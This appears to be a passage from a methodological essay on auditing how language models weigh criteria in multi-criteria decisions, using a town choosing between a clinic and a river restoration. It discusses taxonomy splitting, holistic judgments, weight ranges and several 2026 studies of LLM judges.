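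If the analyst instead fixes the heading weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they no longer vary between taxonomies. The audit then mainly detects changes in scores, which can happen when the model judges a category differently because its parts are named. For these two projects, rescoring the environment alone could not reverse the result, because the clinic would still lead by 0.03 even if the restoration scored 1 on the environment and the clinic scored 0.

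The audit needs a baseline, like the test proposed for rubric weights. The analyst can repeat one taxonomy with its entries in a different order, or reword the case without changing the facts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes useful rewrites for travel plans that affect several people, such as paraphrasing the text, moving evidence and swapping the order of cause and effect in a trade-off. If reordering the entries reverses 10 percent of rankings and regrouping them reverses 12 percent, the taxonomy is probably not the main problem.

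The closest published test on models concerns grading. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) splits individual criteria in medical rubrics, leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged and has the same model grade the same answers again. It predicts that splitting a criterion that requires two things should raise the score, because answers can then get partial credit. Splitting one that accepts either of two things should lower the score, because an answer with only one of them no longer gets full credit. A grader that had only become more lenient would raise the score in both cases. An audit of value totals could likewise predict, before the model answers, which project each regrouping should help.

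Taxonomies can produce different totals because a finer list brings in real information. Suppose a finer list leads the model to account for deaths by drowning, as it did the town's analyst, and the restoration's health score rises to 0.7. The restoration then wins by 0.68 to 0.65 under the fixed weights. The analyst should add the drowning risk to the case description and score the options again under every taxonomy. If the restoration now wins under all of them, the new fact caused the reversal, but if it wins only under the finer lists, the grouping still affects the result.

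Averaging the totals over several taxonomies requires choosing which taxonomies to include. Over the five in the table, the clinic leads by 0.02 on average, but without the one that splits cost, the restoration leads by 0.01. Giving similar taxonomies less weight would still require choosing a measure of similarity. It is better to treat the spread in totals across taxonomies as a warning that the result depends on the categories.

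A small spread doesn't prove that the total is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. A model can also be consistent because the criteria have little effect on its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the meaning of medical grading criteria but kept the graded answers the same. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 17 percent of cases with Gemma and 32 percent with LLaMA. The audit should therefore include a few changes that ought to affect the total. For example, if the case is changed to say that the restoration would pollute the river, the restoration's total should fall.

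### When the sum and the direct judgment disagree

In another new conversation, the analyst also asks the model which project is better overall. Suppose it picks the restoration, although the clinic's sum is higher, at 0.65 to 0.53.

One way to investigate is to calculate which weights would justify the direct judgment. If health and cost keep their ratio of 5 to 2, the restoration wins only when environment has a weight above 0.40. At the residents' exchange rate, where £10 million has a weight of 0.2, full recovery of the river would have to be worth about £24 million instead of £15 million, and the residents can say whether they believe it is.

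The model's overall verdict may differ from the sum for a good reason. If the list left out an effect, the analyst adds it under the right heading and recalculates. If the value of one outcome depends on another, the analyst has to score them together. For example, a clinic may be much less useful if floods regularly cut off the road to it. If the model gives no reason beyond the facts already counted, its verdict is not enough to change the sum.

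The case for direct judgment is strongest when an answer has to be complete. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports Zhang's finding that, on such tasks, models with a detailed rubric did better when they judged the whole answer than when they judged each criterion alone. Splitting the task can make it harder to notice that something is missing. Malaquias (2026), however, argues in *Prosa* that a single overall score is harder to reproduce and hides the reasoning behind it, and that only a strong model can reliably combine so many considerations.

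A direct judgment may also depend on the list of categories. The splitting bias was weaker when people judged complete options, but it did not disappear. Models can even decide by counting criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open models, with any reasoning mode switched off, exactly which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. They instructed the models not to name a winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and explicitly banned going by the majority of criteria. The models still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 such conflicts.

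Some of these choices depended on which answer came first. But in 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, and every time that answer was better on more criteria. If a model judges this way, splitting one criterion into three can reverse its overall verdict, even if it wasn't asked to add anything up.

Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, but they had a rule to follow. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full answers without saying how to trade off the criteria, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those, it did not state the assumption its choice required. An analyst should therefore ask the model to state its trade-off along with its verdict.

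### Verdicts that hold under every acceptable weighting

People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on limits. Suppose everyone in the town accepts that health should have a weight of at least 0.3 and environment at most 0.35. The clinic does worst when environment has 0.35, health has 0.3 and cost has the remaining 0.35. It still leads by 0.045, so it wins under every acceptable weighting and the residents don't have to agree on one. If some residents think environment could deserve 0.45, the clinic trails by 0.065 in its worst case, and the analyst reports that the winner depends on which of the acceptable weights are used.

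Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to model evaluation. An answer wins only if it has the higher total under every weighting that the rubric allows. They tested the rule on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety) and named an overall winner.

On each criterion, A can win, lose or tie, which gives 81 possible patterns. Let m be the minimum weight of every criterion. If A wins three criteria and loses one, its worst case gives each of the three the minimum and the lost criterion everything else. A's lead is then

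3m − (1 − 3m) = 6m − 1

which is positive only if m is above 1/6. If A wins two, ties one and loses one, its worst lead is 5m − 1, so m has to be above 1/5. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported counts. An error is a verdict for the option that the person rejected overall, and the percentages leave out comparisons that the person called a tie.

| Minimum weight of each criterion | What A needs to win | Patterns with a winner | Comparisons with a winner | Errors among verdicts added at this level |
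|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wins on all four | 2 | 17.3% | 0% |
| Above 0, up to 1/6 | At least one win and no losses | 30 | 78.0% | 1.1% |
| Above 1/6, up to 1/5 | The same, or three wins and one loss | 38 | 80.5% | 3.9% |
| Above 1/5, up to 1/4 | More wins than losses | 62 | 87.8% | 13.1% |

With a small positive minimum weight, 22 percent of comparisons get no verdict, and 0.9 percent of the verdicts are wrong. Raising the minimum to 1/5 gives verdicts on another 756 comparisons, but nearly a fifth of comparisons still have none. Verdicts become less reliable as the permitted weights get closer to equal, so it makes sense to have people review the undecided cases.

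The limits can differ between criteria. In another version, Pan and colleagues capped the weight of trust and safety at 0.55 and the weights of the other three criteria at 0.40. Of the 756 comparisons with three wins and one loss, the 238 where the loss was on trust and safety got no verdict. The other 518 still had a winner.

The rule alone does not provide split invariance. Suppose the minimum weight is 0.2, and A wins two criteria, ties one and loses one, which gives no verdict. If someone splits one of A's winning criteria into two and each part gets the same minimum, all five weights must be exactly 0.2, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.2. To prevent this, the minimum must apply to the combined weight of the two parts.

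Agreement between weightings also does not protect against wrong scores. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 23 pairs of answers where four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect, and told it to withhold a verdict in such conflicts. It still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. The result also depends on whose scores are used. When Pan and colleagues replaced a person's own criterion scores with the average of three other people's, disagreement with that person's overall choice rose from 0.6 to 28.8 percent on the same 2,707 comparisons.

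People may have no settled weights to recover. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe people as constructing their values during weighting more than discovering them. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used up to four earlier choices to infer which weights each of 80 people would accept. For two people, no weights fitted the choices. For the others, the inferred limits on the weights allowed some additional verdicts, but where there was a clear answer, 15 percent of these verdicts were wrong.

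The town cannot use statistics alone to work out how much a cleaner river is worth compared with better health. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) re-examines a study of how cash transfers in Ghana affected social distancing. The study combined six outcomes using weights calculated from patterns in the data. The combined effect was positive and significant at the 1 percent level, although none of the six separate effects was. This was partly because the outcome with the largest negative effect also had the most negative weight, so it raised the combined effect. Lau's own method rules out negative weights, but it is designed to estimate one underlying quantity precisely and cannot determine how much different outcomes are worth relative to each other.

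When people's values are unsettled, a range of acceptable weights represents their values more honestly than a single weight, but someone has to set the range. Anyone who prefers to build nothing can prevent a verdict by insisting that the range include an extreme weight. The town can make this harder by agreeing on the headings, the ranges and the limits before anyone sees the scores, and by including one taxonomy from each side in the audit. It also needs to decide in advance what happens when there is no verdict, because if the default is to do nothing, people who prefer the status quo will get their way in every undecided case.
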